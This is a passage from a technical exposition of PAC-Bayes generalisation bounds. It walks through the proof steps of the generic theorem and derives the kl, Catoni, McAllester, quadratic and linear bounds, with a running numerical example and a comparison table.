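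X_P(S) is the same for all posteriors, but the divergence depends on the posterior. Seldin contrasts this with bounds based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, whose complexity term is fixed in advance by the richness of the whole family of predictors. Sucker and Ochs connect the guarantee for all posteriors at once with the variational form of the inequality, and point out that some PAC-Bayes bounds do not have this form.

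### Posteriors with mass where the prior has none

If Q puts mass where P has none, KL(Q||P) is infinite and the inequality is empty. Bégin and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

If we replaced the infinite divergence with any finite value, the inequality could fail. Suppose Q gives probability 0.01 to a set of predictors that has probability zero under P. Let φ equal t on that set and 0 elsewhere. The average of φ under Q is 0.01t, which grows without limit as t increases, but the average of exp φ under P is 1 for every t, so its logarithm stays at 0. Predictors that the prior excludes likewise have no effect on X_P(S), so an upper bound on X_P(S) does not limit the gap between their true and empirical risks. It causes no problem if P covers predictors that Q leaves out, because X_P(S) then only includes some extra positive terms.

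With a continuous prior, a posterior concentrated on one trained network falls into this case. Alquier's formula for Gaussians shows how the divergence grows as Q shrinks towards a point. If P is centred at 0 with standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and Q is centred at m with standard deviation s, then

KL(Q||P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

With ten parameters, σ = 1 and both distributions centred at 0, the divergence is 18.1 for s = 0.1, 41.1 for s = 0.01 and 64.1 for s = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in s adds d log 10, or about 23. With a million parameters, it would add about 2.3 million.

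## The steps that use probability: Markov's inequality, swapping expectations and the supremum over risk

After the first two steps, the right-hand side contains X_P(S), the average of exp(NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h))) over predictors h drawn from P. The rest of the proof compares X_P(S) with its mean over samples S, then bounds that mean from above.

### Markov's inequality

A non-negative random variable Y is rarely much larger than its mean. By Markov's inequality, Y is at most E[Y]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise, Y would exceed E[Y]/δ with probability greater than δ, and its mean would be greater than δ · E[Y]/δ = E[Y], which is impossible.

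X_P(S) is an average of exponentials, so it is positive even if Δ takes negative values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S, therefore,

X_P(S) ≤ (1/δ) E_{S′}[X_P(S′)],

where S′ is again a second sample from D. Taking logarithms and adding KL(Q||P) gives, for every posterior Q at once,

NΔ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q)) ≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_{S′}[X_P(S′)] + log(1/δ).

The proof allows for a bad sample only when it applies Markov's inequality, and this step uses all of δ. It applies the inequality once, to one random variable, so it needs no union bound. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) follows the same pattern to bound the value of a randomised policy. In that proof, the random variable's mean is at most √2, and Markov's inequality gives a high-probability event that does not involve the posterior.

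Maurer calls Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. Suppose, for example, that every predictor under P is a copy of one function with true risk 1/2, that N = 1,000 and that Δ is the binary kl. The mean of X_P(S) is then 40.3, and with δ = 0.05 Markov's inequality gives a limit of 806. But X_P(S) stays below 7 on about 95% of samples. It exceeds 806 only if the function makes fewer than 443 or more than 557 errors, which happens on about 0.03% of samples, compared with the 5% allowed by δ.

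The mean is so large because most of it comes from samples that almost never occur. A sample with no errors has probability 2^(−1000), but X_P(S) is 2^1000 on it, so it contributes 1 to the mean. The samples with 443 to 557 errors contribute only 2.9 of the 40.3. The logarithm and the division by N reduce the effect on the bound, so replacing 806 with 7 would lower the limit on the kl by only about 0.005.

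### Swapping the two expectations

The mean of X_P(S′) is a double average, over samples and over predictors. The next step reverses the order:

E_{S′} E_{h∼P}[exp(NΔ(R_{S′}(h), R_D(h)))] = E_{h∼P} E_{S′}[exp(NΔ(R_{S′}(h), R_D(h)))].

Tonelli's theorem permits swapping the two expectations for any non-negative function, even when the result is infinite. The swap changes the inner average from one over a family of predictors on a single sample to one over samples for a single fixed predictor, whose errors have a known distribution.

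With finitely many samples and predictors, the swap only changes the order of a sum. Write g(h, S) for exp(NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h))). Then

Σ_S Pr(S) Σ_h P(h) g(h, S) = Σ_h P(h) Σ_S Pr(S) g(h, S).

The factor P(h) can move outside the sum over samples because it is the same for every sample. If the user chose a different prior P_S for each sample, the weight P_S(h) would have to stay inside. A prior that favours predictors with few errors on S would give a predictor the most weight on the samples where its empirical risk is misleadingly low.

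For example, let each input consist of 1,000 random bits, and let the label be one more coin flip that has nothing to do with the input. Predictor j outputs the j-th bit, so all 1,000 predictors have a true risk of 1/2. Take N = 10, δ = 0.05 and Δ = kl, for which the moment term is 4.66. After seeing the sample, a user puts all of the prior's weight on the predictor with the fewest errors and then chooses Q = P. The divergence is zero. If the selected predictor made no errors, the theorem's formula gives

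p̄ = 1 − exp(−log(4.66/0.05)/10) = 0.36,

which is wrong, because the true risk is 0.5. At least one of the 1,000 predictors makes no errors on 62% of samples, so a bound that should fail at most 5% of the time fails 62% of the time.

Markov's inequality still holds in this example. The mistake is using 4.66 as the mean of X_P(S), which is about 654 for this prior. With the correct value, p̄ is 0.61 and the bound holds. If the prior had been uniform and fixed in advance, with Q on the same predictor, the divergence would have been log 1000 and the limit 0.68.

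In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version of the theorem that leaves the mean of X_P(S) in the bound. In this version, the prior can depend on the sample, the loss can be unbounded and the data need not be i.i.d. They observe that the usual assumptions serve only to control the mean of X_P(S).

### Which priors the swap allows

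P must be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk, but it can depend on other data. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes the standard approach, which is to split S into two parts, train the prior on the first and compute the empirical risk on the second. Conditional on the first part, the prior is fixed and the second part is still an i.i.d. sample from D, so the expectations can still be swapped. Q may depend on both parts.

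The drawback is that N becomes the size of the second part. In the earlier worked example, with N = 1,000, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side was 0.0271. If the user builds the prior from half the data, the divergence has to fall below 6.8 to improve on that figure, which it often does. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows, for bounds that are linear in the empirical risk, that a prior trained on part of the data can give a tighter bound than even the best prior that ignores the data, and that this improvement can make an otherwise vacuous bound non-vacuous.

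P may also depend on the distribution D, as *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out, because D is fixed before anyone draws the sample. The difficulty is practical, since the user does not know D and so may be unable to compute the divergence. The same work therefore allows a prior that depends on the whole sample, provided that it changes little when the sample changes. The measure of stability is ε-differential privacy: replacing one example may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For the binary kl, the right-hand side becomes

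(1/N) [ KL(Q||P_S) + log(4√N/δ) + Nε²/2 + ε√((N/2) log(4/δ)) ].

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.0012 to the usual right-hand side when ε = 0.01 and 0.0104 when ε = 0.1.

Another approach is to bound the mean of X_P(S) without swapping. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, does this for priors with a density proportional to exp H(h, S), where replacing one example changes H by at most c. For losses in [0, 1] and an exponent of λ(R_D(h) − R_S(h)), the logarithm of the mean is at most

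(N/8) (λ/N + 2c)².

Setting c = 0 gives the limit for a prior that ignores the sample, which is 1.25 when N = 1,000 and λ = 100. For the same N and λ, a prior proportional to exp(−50 R_S(h)) gives c = 0.05 and raises the limit to 5.

### The binomial count

After the swap, h is fixed while S′ varies. Under the zero-one loss, its error count N·R_{S′}(h) is binomial, so with r = R_D(h) the inner average is the finite sum that appears in the moment term:

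E_{S′}[exp(NΔ(R_{S′}(h), r))] = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(N, k) r^k (1 − r)^(N−k) exp(NΔ(k/N, r)).

Call this sum B(r). Everything about D and h has dropped out except the single number r.

The calculation relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose instead the sample were ten copies of one random example. A predictor with true risk 1/2 would then make either no errors or ten, each with probability 1/2. For the binary kl, exp(10 kl) is 1,024 in both cases, so the mean would be 1,024 rather than 4.66.

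### Maurer's lemma for other losses

When losses can take any value between 0 and 1, N·R_{S′}(h) need not be a whole number, and its distribution depends on more than its mean. A lemma from Maurer's 2004 note reduces this case to the binomial one. Let X_1, …, X_N be independent random variables in [0, 1]. Replace each X_i by a coin flip X_i′ that equals 1 with probability E[X_i] and 0 otherwise, with the flips independent of one another. Then for every convex function f on [0, 1]^N,

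E[f(X_1, …, X_N)] ≤ E[f(X_1′, …, X_N′)].

For a single variable x in [0, 1], the proof uses the fact that x is the average of 0 and 1 with weights 1 − x and x. Convexity then gives f(x) ≤ (1 − x)f(0) + x f(1). Taking expectations replaces x on the right-hand side by its mean, so that side becomes the expectation of f at the coin flip.

For N variables, the same argument writes any point (x_1, …, x_N) of the cube [0, 1]^N as a weighted average of the cube's corners. A corner's weight is the probability that N independent coin flips produce it, where the i-th coin shows 1 with probability x_i. Because f is convex, its value at the point is at most the weighted average of its values at the corners. Each weight is a product with one factor per variable, and the variables are independent, so taking the expectation replaces every x_i with its mean. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011)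 adapts the argument to certain dependent variables by replacing them one at a time, from the last to the first.

In the theorem, the variables are the losses of h on the N examples, and f is exp(NΔ(their average, r)). This function is convex because the average is linear in the losses, Δ is convex, and the exponential function is convex and increasing. This is the proof's second use of the convexity of Δ. The first, in Jensen's inequality, needed Δ to be jointly convex in both arguments, but r is constant here, so convexity in the first argument is enough. After the replacement, the number of ones is binomial and the expectation is at most B(r).

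The lemma uses only the mean of the loss, so the bound is no tighter when the losses vary less than coin flips with the same mean. With N = 2 and Δ(q, p) = 2(q − p)², consider three losses with mean 1/2. The inner average is 1 for a loss that always equals 1/2, 1.21 for a loss spread evenly over [0, 1], and 1.86 for a coin flip. The theorem uses 1.86 for all three.

### The supremum over risk

The mean of X_P(S′) is at most E_{h∼P}[B(R_D(h))]. The true risks R_D(h) are unknown and can differ between predictors. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so this expectation is at most the supremum of B(r) over all r in [0, 1]. That supremum is the moment term I_Δ(N), which completes the proof.

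For the binary kl, this step usually costs nothing. The definition of kl gives

exp(N kl(k/N, r)) = ( (k/N)/r )^k ( (1 − k/N)/(1 − r) )^(N−k),

and multiplying by r^k (1 − r)^(N−k) cancels every r. What remains is

B(r) = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(N, k) (k/N)^k (1 − k/N)^(N−k),

the same number for every r strictly between 0 and 1. At r = 0 and r = 1 the error count is certain and B(r) is 1, so the supremum loses something only if P gives weight to predictors that are always right or always wrong. The computations of Germain and colleagues in 2009 show that r also cancels for the penalty functions behind Catoni's bounds, where B(r) equals 1 throughout. Foong and colleagues note that for some choices of Δ the step can be left out altogether.

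With the squared penalty 2(q − p)², B(r) depends on r. At N = 1,000 it is about 7.6 for r = 1/2 and 1.25 for r = 0.1. If every predictor under P had a true risk of 0.1, taking the supremum would add log(7.6/1.25)/1000, or 0.0018, to the right-hand side. The user has to accept this increase, because they cannot tell which values of r occur without knowing D. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same chain, from Maurer's lemma to the binomial sum and then to the supremum, to bound a moment of the binary kl.

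### The whole proof, and other orders of the steps

With g(h, S) for the exponential and B(r) for the binomial sum, the complete argument is as follows.

NΔ(R_S(Q), R_D(Q))

≤ E_Q[NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h))] (Jensen's inequality)

≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_P[g(h, S)] (change of measure)

≤ KL(Q||P) + log( E_{S′} E_P[g(h, S′)] / δ ) (Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ)

= KL(Q||P) + log( E_P E_{S′}[g(h, S′)] / δ ) (swap)

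≤ KL(Q||P) + log( E_P[B(R_D(h))] / δ ) (binomial count, an equality for the zero-one loss)

≤ KL(Q||P) + log( I_Δ(N) / δ ) (supremum over risk)

Dividing by N gives the theorem.

Bégin and colleagues arranged the steps in this order in 2016. The 2009 proof first applies Markov's inequality to the same X_P(S) and takes logarithms. It then uses Jensen's inequality twice. The first use, on the logarithm, carries out the change of measure, which Germain and colleagues state as a separate lemma in their 2015 article. The second uses the convexity of Δ to pass from the average penalty to the penalty at the average risks.

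Both orders give the same inequality up to the Markov step, where the 2009 theorem stops. The 2016 order starts from the quantity of interest and bounds it one step at a time, so a reader can replace a single step or measure how much it loosens the bound.

Maurer's 2004 proof for the binary kl puts Markov's inequality last and applies it to a different random variable. Maurer first fixes a learning algorithm, a rule that assigns a posterior Q_S to each sample, and shows that the mean of

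exp( N kl(R_S(Q_S), R_D(Q_S)) − KL(Q_S||P) )

is at most 2√N. Markov's inequality then gives a bound for that algorithm alone. To cover all posteriors at once, Maurer chooses the algorithm that returns the worst posterior for each sample. If the bound holds for that posterior, it holds for every other one on the same sample. The 2009 and 2016 proofs do not need this extra choice, because X_P(S) does not contain Q.

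## Which known bounds follow from which penalty function

To derive a particular bound from the theorem, we check that Δ is convex, find the moment term I_Δ(N) or an upper limit for it, and solve the resulting inequality for the true risk p. To keep the formulas short, write

α = (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)) / N.

The theorem then becomes Δ(q, p) ≤ α + log I_Δ(N) / N. In the running example, where N = 1,000, q = 0.05, KL(Q||P) = 20 and δ = 0.05, α is 0.0230. The bounds below differ only in Δ and the size of the second term.

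### The binary kl

We saw in the last step of the proof that r cancels when Δ = kl, which leaves

I_kl(N) = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(N, k) (k/N)^k (1 − k/N)^(N−k).

For N = 2, the three terms are 1, ½ (2 · ½ · ½) and 1. Their sum is 2.5, which lies between √2 ≈ 1.41 and 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

Each term is the probability of exactly k successes in N trials when the success probability is k/N. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most N + 1, and Langford and Seeger used this value. Most of the terms are much smaller than 1, however. Seldin gives Maurer's sharper argument, which uses Stirling's approximation to the factorial. For k between 1 and N − 1, the k-th term is at most

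e^(1/(12N)) √( N / (2πk(N − k)) ).

The sum of 1/√(k(N − k)) over these k is at most π. Adding the two end terms, which are both 1, gives

I_kl(N) ≤ 2 + e^(1/(12N)) √(πN/2).

The right-hand side is below 2√N from N = 8 onwards, and direct calculation covers the smaller values. At N = 1,000 it is 41.6, compared with 40.3 for the exact sum and 63.2 for 2√N. Stirling's approximation in the other direction shows that the sum is at least √N when N is 88 or more, and direct calculation again covers the smaller values. A more careful estimate therefore cannot remove the growth with √N.

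With the limit 2√N, the theorem becomes the Langford-Seeger-Maurer bound, usually called the PAC-Bayes-kl bound:

kl(q, p) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + log(2√N/δ) ) / N.

The right-hand side, c, is 0.0271 in the example, and inversion gives the limit of 11.7% found earlier. Replacing 2√N with N + 1 would raise the limit to 12.1%.

### The squared difference

McAllester's bound corresponds to Δ(q, p) = 2(q − p)². We can get its moment term from the previous one through Pinsker's inequality,

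kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

To prove it, fix q and differentiate kl(q, p) − 2(p − q)² with respect to p. The derivative is

(p − q) ( 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4 ).

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore decreases until p = q, where it is zero, and increases after that.

The squared penalty never exceeds the kl, so its moment term is at most 2√N as well. Taking square roots in the theorem gives

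p ≤ q + √( (KL(Q||P) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

Evaluating this formula requires no numerical search. In the example it gives 16.6%, while the constants in McAllester's 2003 version give 17.6%.

The limit is well above 11.7% because the squared penalty is too small when the risk is low. At q = 0.05 and p = 0.117, the kl is 0.0271 and the squared penalty is only 0.0090. The error count has a much smaller variance for a predictor that errs 10% of the time than for one that errs half the time, so a gap of 0.067 is less likely. The kl reflects this difference, but the squared penalty depends only on the size of the gap. Using the exact value of the moment term at N = 1,000, about 7.6, in place of 63.2 lowers the limit only to 16.2%.

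### Catoni's penalty

Catoni's bounds have a parameter β > 0, which the user fixes in advance. Germain and colleagues derive them by starting from a penalty that is linear in the empirical risk,

Δ(q, p) = F(p) − βq,

and leaving F open. With k errors, exp(NΔ(k/N, r)) is exp(NF(r)) times e^(−βk). For independent examples, the average of e^(−βk) is a product of N equal factors, each of them the average for one example: 1 − r + re^(−β). The binomial sum is therefore

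B(r) = ( e^F(r) (1 − r(1 − e^(−β))) )^N.

We can now choose F to make this equal to 1 for every r:

F(p) = −log(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))).

This function is convex because it is minus the logarithm of a linear function. The resulting penalty is

C_β(q, p) = −log(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq,

and its moment term is exactly 1 for the zero-one loss. For other losses in [0, 1], Maurer's lemma shows that 1 is still an upper limit. The second term in the theorem vanishes, leaving C_β(q, p) ≤ α. Moving βq to the right, exponentiating and rearranging gives

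p ≤ ( 1 − exp(−βq − α) ) / ( 1 − e^(−β) ).

For β = 1 in the example, the numerator is 1 − exp(−0.0730) = 0.0704 and the denominator is 0.632, so Catoni's bound is 11.1%. The same calculation gives 11.9% for β = 0.5 and 13.4% for β = 2. Catoni's bound is below the kl bound of 11.7% for any β between about 0.53 and 1.37. When β is very small, Catoni's bound is roughly q + α/β, which is large. When β is very large and q is positive, the exponential term approaches 0 and the bound approaches 1.

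### A linear penalty

An even simpler choice is Δ(q, p) = β(p − q), again with β > 0 fixed in advance. To limit the moment term we use Hoeffding's lemma. If X lies in [0, 1] and has mean r, then

E[exp(β(r − X))] ≤ exp(β²/8).

The proof treats the logarithm of the left-hand side as a function of β. This function and its slope are both zero at β = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of a variable in [0, 1], which is at most 1/4, so Taylor's theorem gives the limit β²/8. For N independent losses the averages multiply, and I_Δ(N) is at most exp(Nβ²/8). Dividing the theorem's inequality by β gives

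p ≤ q + β/8 + α/β.

Alquier begins the tutorial with this bound because small changes to its proof produce many variants, not because it is especially tight. He writes λ for βN. In the example, the bound gives 15.8% for β = 0.5 and 19.8% for β = 1. Its best value is 15.7%, at β = √(8α) = 0.43.

Hoeffding's lemma causes very little of this looseness. For β = 1, the exact moment term is exp(0.1233N), and the lemma gives exp(0.125N). The supremum over r causes much more, because the bound uses the largest average, which occurs at r = 0.58. For a predictor with true risk 0.1, the average is only exp(0.035N).

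Catoni's penalty avoids this loss because F(p) adjusts to the true risk. Applied to a coin flip with mean p, Hoeffding's lemma says that

−log(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) ≥ βp − β²/8,

so C_β(q, p) is at least β(p − q) − β²/8 everywhere. For the same β, Catoni's bound is therefore never larger than the linear one.

### The kl as the maximum of Catoni's penalties

The kl bound has no parameter but includes log(2√N), while Catoni's bounds have a parameter and no such term. Proposition 2.1 of the 2009 paper connects them. For 0 ≤ q ≤ p < 1,

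max over β ≥ 0 of C_β(q, p) = kl(q, p).

Germain and colleagues state this without proof, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose 0 < q < p < 1. The derivative of C_β(q, p) with respect to β is

pe^(−β) / (1 − p + pe^(−β)) − q.

It decreases from p − q at β = 0 towards −q, so it is zero at exactly one point, the maximum. Solving for that point gives

e^β = p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ),

which makes the best β the logarithm of the odds ratio between the two risks. At this β, the expression 1 − p + pe^(−β) simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and substituting it into the penalty gives

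C_β(q, p) = log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − q log( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

= q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = kl(q, p).

If q = p, the maximum is zero, at β = 0. If q = 0 and p > 0, no finite β attains the maximum, and C_β(0, p) increases towards kl(0, p) = −log(1 − p) as β grows without limit. Foong and colleagues treat this case separately.

Therefore kl(q, p) ≤ α holds exactly when C_β(q, p) ≤ α for every β > 0, so inverting the kl inequality gives the smallest limit that any of Catoni's bounds can reach for the same q and α. In the example, this limit is 11.07%, at β = 0.86. The kl bound has the same left-hand side but adds log(2√N)/N = 0.0041 to the right-hand side, which raises the limit to 11.73%.

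The smaller number is not a guarantee, because β = 0.86 was chosen using q and KL(Q||P), which the user knows only after seeing the data. A user who fixes β beforehand has to report the bound for that value, which is 11.1% for β = 1 and 13.4% for β = 2. No one has proved that the bound without log(2√N) is valid, so Foong and colleagues call it the conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

### Explicit bounds from smaller penalties

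The argument used for the squared penalty shows that any convex Δ that never exceeds the kl has a moment term of at most 2√N. Similarly, any convex Δ that never exceeds C_β has a moment term of at most 1. Both kinds of Δ give valid bounds that are looser than those from the kl and C_β but may be easier to solve for p.

A refinement of Pinsker's inequality says that, for q < p,

kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)² / (2p).

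For fixed p, the kl as a function of q is zero at q = p, and so is its slope. Its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is at least 1/p for all q up to p, so by Taylor's theorem the kl is at least (p − q)²/(2p) when q ≤ p. This lower limit is larger than Pinsker's when p is below 1/4 and smaller when p is above 1/4. If we set it to zero for p ≤ q, it is jointly convex, so we could also use it directly as the penalty in the theorem.

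Applying this inequality to the kl bound gives

p − q ≤ √(2pc),

with the unknown p on both sides. One way to solve this is to treat it as a quadratic inequality in √p. The result is the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, which Foong and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Rivasplata and co-authors:

p ≤ ( √(q + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

In the example this is 13.6%.

The other way is to separate p from c. For any λ > 0, √(2pc) is at most λp/2 + c/λ, because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. Collecting the terms in p gives the PAC-Bayes-λ bound of Thiemann and co-authors (2017), for λ between 0 and 2:

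p ≤ q / (1 − λ/2) + c / ( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

The best λ is 2/(√(2q/c + 1) + 1), and substituting it recovers the quadratic bound exactly. In the example, λ = 0.63 gives 13.6% and λ = 1 gives 15.4%. Unlike β, λ may depend on the data, because the inequality between the two means is deterministic and holds for every λ, so all of these bounds hold on any sample where the kl bound holds. Seldin points out that the bound is convex in Q when λ is fixed and convex in λ when Q is fixed, which helps in minimising it.

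Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 bound is a further simplification,

p ≤ q + √(2qc) + 2c,

and gives 15.6%. Its form shows how the result depends on the sample size. If q = 0, the square root vanishes and the limit is 2c, which shrinks like 1/N apart from a logarithm. McAllester's square-root bound shrinks only like 1/√N. With c = 0.0271 and no training errors, the square-root bound gives 11.6%, Tolstikhin and Seldin's 5.4% and the kl bound itself 2.7%.

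McAllester's 2013 tutorial contains a linear bound that follows from Catoni's in two steps. First, 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, so we can replace the numerator of Catoni's bound by βq + α:

p ≤ (βq + α) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Alquier lists a bound of this form as a consequence of Catoni's. For β = 1 it gives 11.5%. The second step uses 1 − e^(−β) ≥ β(1 − β/2) in the denominator, for β between 0 and 2:

p ≤ ( q + α/β ) / (1 − β/2).

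This gives 12.8% for β = 0.5 and 14.6% for β = 1. The formula is the PAC-Bayes-λ bound with β in place of λ and α in place of c. Using α removes the log(2√N) term, but β must then be fixed before the data arrive, whereas the bound with c holds for all values of λ at once.

These two bounds are related in the same way as the kl bound and Catoni's. The 2013 bound corresponds to the penalty β(1 − β/2)p − βq, whose maximum over β is (p − q)²/(2p) when q < p. Similarly, the linear penalty with its Hoeffding correction, β(p − q) − β²/8, has a maximum over β of 2(p − q)², which is the penalty in the square-root bound.

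The table compares the bounds on the running example. Where β appears, the three percentages are for β = 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Bound | Penalty Δ(q, p) | Limit on I_Δ(N) | Upper limit on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | kl(q, p) | 2√N | 11.7% |
| Quadratic, or λ at its best value | (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p | 2√N | 13.6% |
| Square-root | 2(q − p)² | 2√N | 16.6% |
| Catoni | C_β(q, p) | 1 | 11.9%, 11.1%, 13.4% |
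| McAllester 2013 | β(1 − β/2)p − βq | 1 | 12.8%, 14.6%, none |
| Linear with Hoeffding's lemma | β(p − q) | exp(Nβ²/8) | 15.8%, 19.8%, 31.1% |

Bégin and colleagues also list a penalty for transductive learning, in which the learner classifies a fixed, finite set of items after seeing the labels of a random fraction f of them. The penalty is kl(q, p) + ((1 − f)/f) kl((p − fq)/(1 − f), p), where (p − fq)/(1 − f) is the risk on the unlabelled items. Its moment term requires a separate calculation because sampling without replacement makes the error count hypergeometric instead of binomial.

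### Does the theorem cover all known bounds?

The theorem covers the bounds that the 2009 paper discusses, which are those of McAllester, Seeger, Langford and Catoni. The paper's abstract says that "all known PAC-Bayes risk bounds are obtained as particular cases", but other PAC-Bayes bounds already existed and more have appeared since. Foong and colleagues say more accurately that the theorem covers "a wide range" of PAC-Bayes bounds.

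Some of the exceptions are in Catoni's 2007 monograph. Bégin and colleagues cite it among works with bounds that contain no divergence and apply only to restricted families of posteriors. Catoni's localised bounds also need an argument that the generic theorem does not provide. As Alquier explains, they start from a prior with weights proportional to P(h) exp(−βR_D(h)), which favours predictors with low true risk. The theorem allows such a prior, but the user cannot compute the divergence from it. Catoni therefore proves a second high-probability inequality, which replaces that divergence with one from a computable prior based on the empirical risks, plus correction terms.

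Other bounds assert something different. The theorem limits the average risk under Q, and a single predictor drawn from Q can have a much higher risk than the average. Alquier proves a bound for one such draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

R_D(h) ≤ R_S(h) + β/8 + ( log(Q(h)/P(h)) + log(1/δ) ) / (βN).

The proof starts from the same exponential average as the linear bound but does not take a supremum over posteriors. The bound therefore contains the log-ratio for the drawn predictor instead of KL(Q||P), which is the average of that log-ratio under Q.

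Bounds that use a variance estimate are further from the theorem, because Δ depends only on the two average risks. The empirical Bernstein inequality, due to Maurer and Pontil, also takes into account how much the individual losses vary. For a single predictor fixed in advance it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_D(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( 2v log(2/δ) / N ) + 7 log(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)),

where v is the sample variance of the losses. Take N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.5. If every loss equals 0.5, v is zero and the limit is 50.9%. If half the losses are 0 and half are 1, the limit is 55.2%. The kl inequality for a single predictor gives 53.9% in both cases. The variance estimate therefore helps with losses that vary little. Under the zero-one loss, the sample variance of a single predictor's losses is a function of its empirical risk and adds no information.

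Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 paper extends this inequality to a PAC-Bayes-empirical-Bernstein bound. No choice of Δ(q, p) gives a bound of this kind. For the single-predictor version, Seldin explains that the 2 in log(2/δ) comes from a union bound over two events, one for the variance and one for the mean.

The version of the 2009 theorem with an arbitrary function φ(h, S) in place of NΔ does lead to some variance-sensitive bounds. As Seldin notes, a key consideration in choosing φ is whether we can bound the average of exp φ over samples. One suitable φ comes from an inequality by Fan and co-authors, called the unexpected Bernstein lemma. For a loss X of at most 1 and λ between 0 and 1,

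E[ exp( λ(E[X] − X) + (λ + log(1 − λ))X² ) ] ≤ 1.

If φ is the sum of these exponents over the N examples, the average of exp φ is at most 1. Writing s for the Q-average of the mean squared loss on the sample, we get

p ≤ q + s · (−λ − log(1 − λ))/λ + α/λ.

Under the zero-one loss, X² = X, so s = q and the formula reduces to (βq + α)/(1 − e^(−β)). This is the intermediate bound between Catoni's and McAllester's 2013 bound, with λ = 1 − e^(−β). For λ = 0.5 it gives 11.5% in the running example. If every loss were 0.05, s would be 0.0025 and the formula's limit would fall to 9.7%, while the kl bound would stay at 11.7%.

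The split-kl inequality of Wu and co-authors, which Seldin describes, instead writes a loss with K + 1 possible values as a weighted sum of K binary losses and applies the kl bound to each one with failure probability δ/K. For a loss that can be 0, ½ or 1, the first binary loss records whether the loss is at least ½ and the second whether it is 1, each with weight ½. Suppose every loss on the sample is ½, with N, KL(Q||P) and δ as in the running example. The first binary loss then has an empirical risk of 1 and the second 0. Applying the kl bound to each with δ/2 gives limits of 1 and 0.027, which average to a limit of 51.4% on the true risk. Applying the kl bound once to the original loss gives 61.5%.

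## Why the bound holds for a posterior chosen by minimising it

Once P, Δ and δ are fixed, every bound derived so far depends on the posterior only through q and KL(Q||P). A learner can therefore search for the posterior that minimises the bound, using the same sample used to compute it. The bound still holds for the chosen posterior because the generic theorem's failure probability covers all posteriors together. This kind of search would invalidate the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval.

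### Two orders of quantifiers

Write p̄(Q, S) for the upper limit on the true risk that inversion gives for posterior Q and sample S. Compare two statements:

(1) For each posterior Q, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, R_D(Q) ≤ p̄(Q, S).

(2) With probability at least 1 − δ over S, for every posterior Q, R_D(Q) ≤ p̄(Q, S).

Under statement (1), each posterior has its own set of bad samples, on which the bound fails. Each set has probability at most δ, but the sets can differ, and together they may cover almost every sample. A learner who picks Q after seeing S can then end up, on nearly every sample, with a posterior for which the bound fails. Under statement (2), all posteriors share one set of bad samples, which has probability at most δ. On any other sample, the bound holds for whichever posterior the learner picks.

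The theorem has the form of statement (2) because of the step that uses Markov's inequality. Let G be the set of samples for which

X_P(S) ≤ E_{S′}[X_P(S′)] / δ.

By Markov's inequality, the sample S lies in G with probability at least 1 − δ. G depends on P, Δ, δ and D, but not on Q. When S is in G, the first two steps of the proof hold for every Q, so the bound does too. Let Q̂ be any rule that turns a sample into a posterior. Then R_D(Q̂(S)) ≤ p̄(Q̂(S), S) whenever S is in G, so the bound fails for this rule with probability at most δ.

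Minimisation is one such rule, and the argument also covers a search that stops early or reaches only a local minimum. An exact minimiser's limit is no larger than p̄(Q, S) for any other Q, so on a sample in G its true risk lies below the limit of every posterior. This last guarantee does not extend to a local minimum. Even an exact minimum does not show whether more data would lower the limit, and Alquier recommends a different kind of bound for that question.

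Germain and colleagues relied on this freedom in 2009. One of their algorithms chooses Catoni's parameter by cross-validation on the training set, runs gradient descent from up to 100 random starting points, and then rescales the resulting weight vector to minimise the kl bound. They computed the bound on the same training set and did not reduce δ for any of these choices. They also computed it for classifiers trained by AdaBoost, which does not use the bound.

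Rivasplata and colleagues prefer to state PAC-Bayes theorems for one fixed rule from samples to posteriors, because this makes the dependence on the data explicit. The usual form holds for all posteriors simultaneously, which they call an "apparent advantage". If the fixed-rule theorem holds for every rule, the two forms are equally strong, apart from technical conditions, because one possible rule picks the worst posterior for each sample, as in Maurer's proof. Statement (1) is weaker than both because its Q cannot depend on S.

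### A thousand coin flips

The 1,000 coin-flip predictors from the discussion of data-dependent priors, each with a true risk of 0.5, illustrate the problem with statement (1). Let N = 100 and δ = 0.05. The number of errors a predictor makes has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, but the best of the 1,000 makes about 34.

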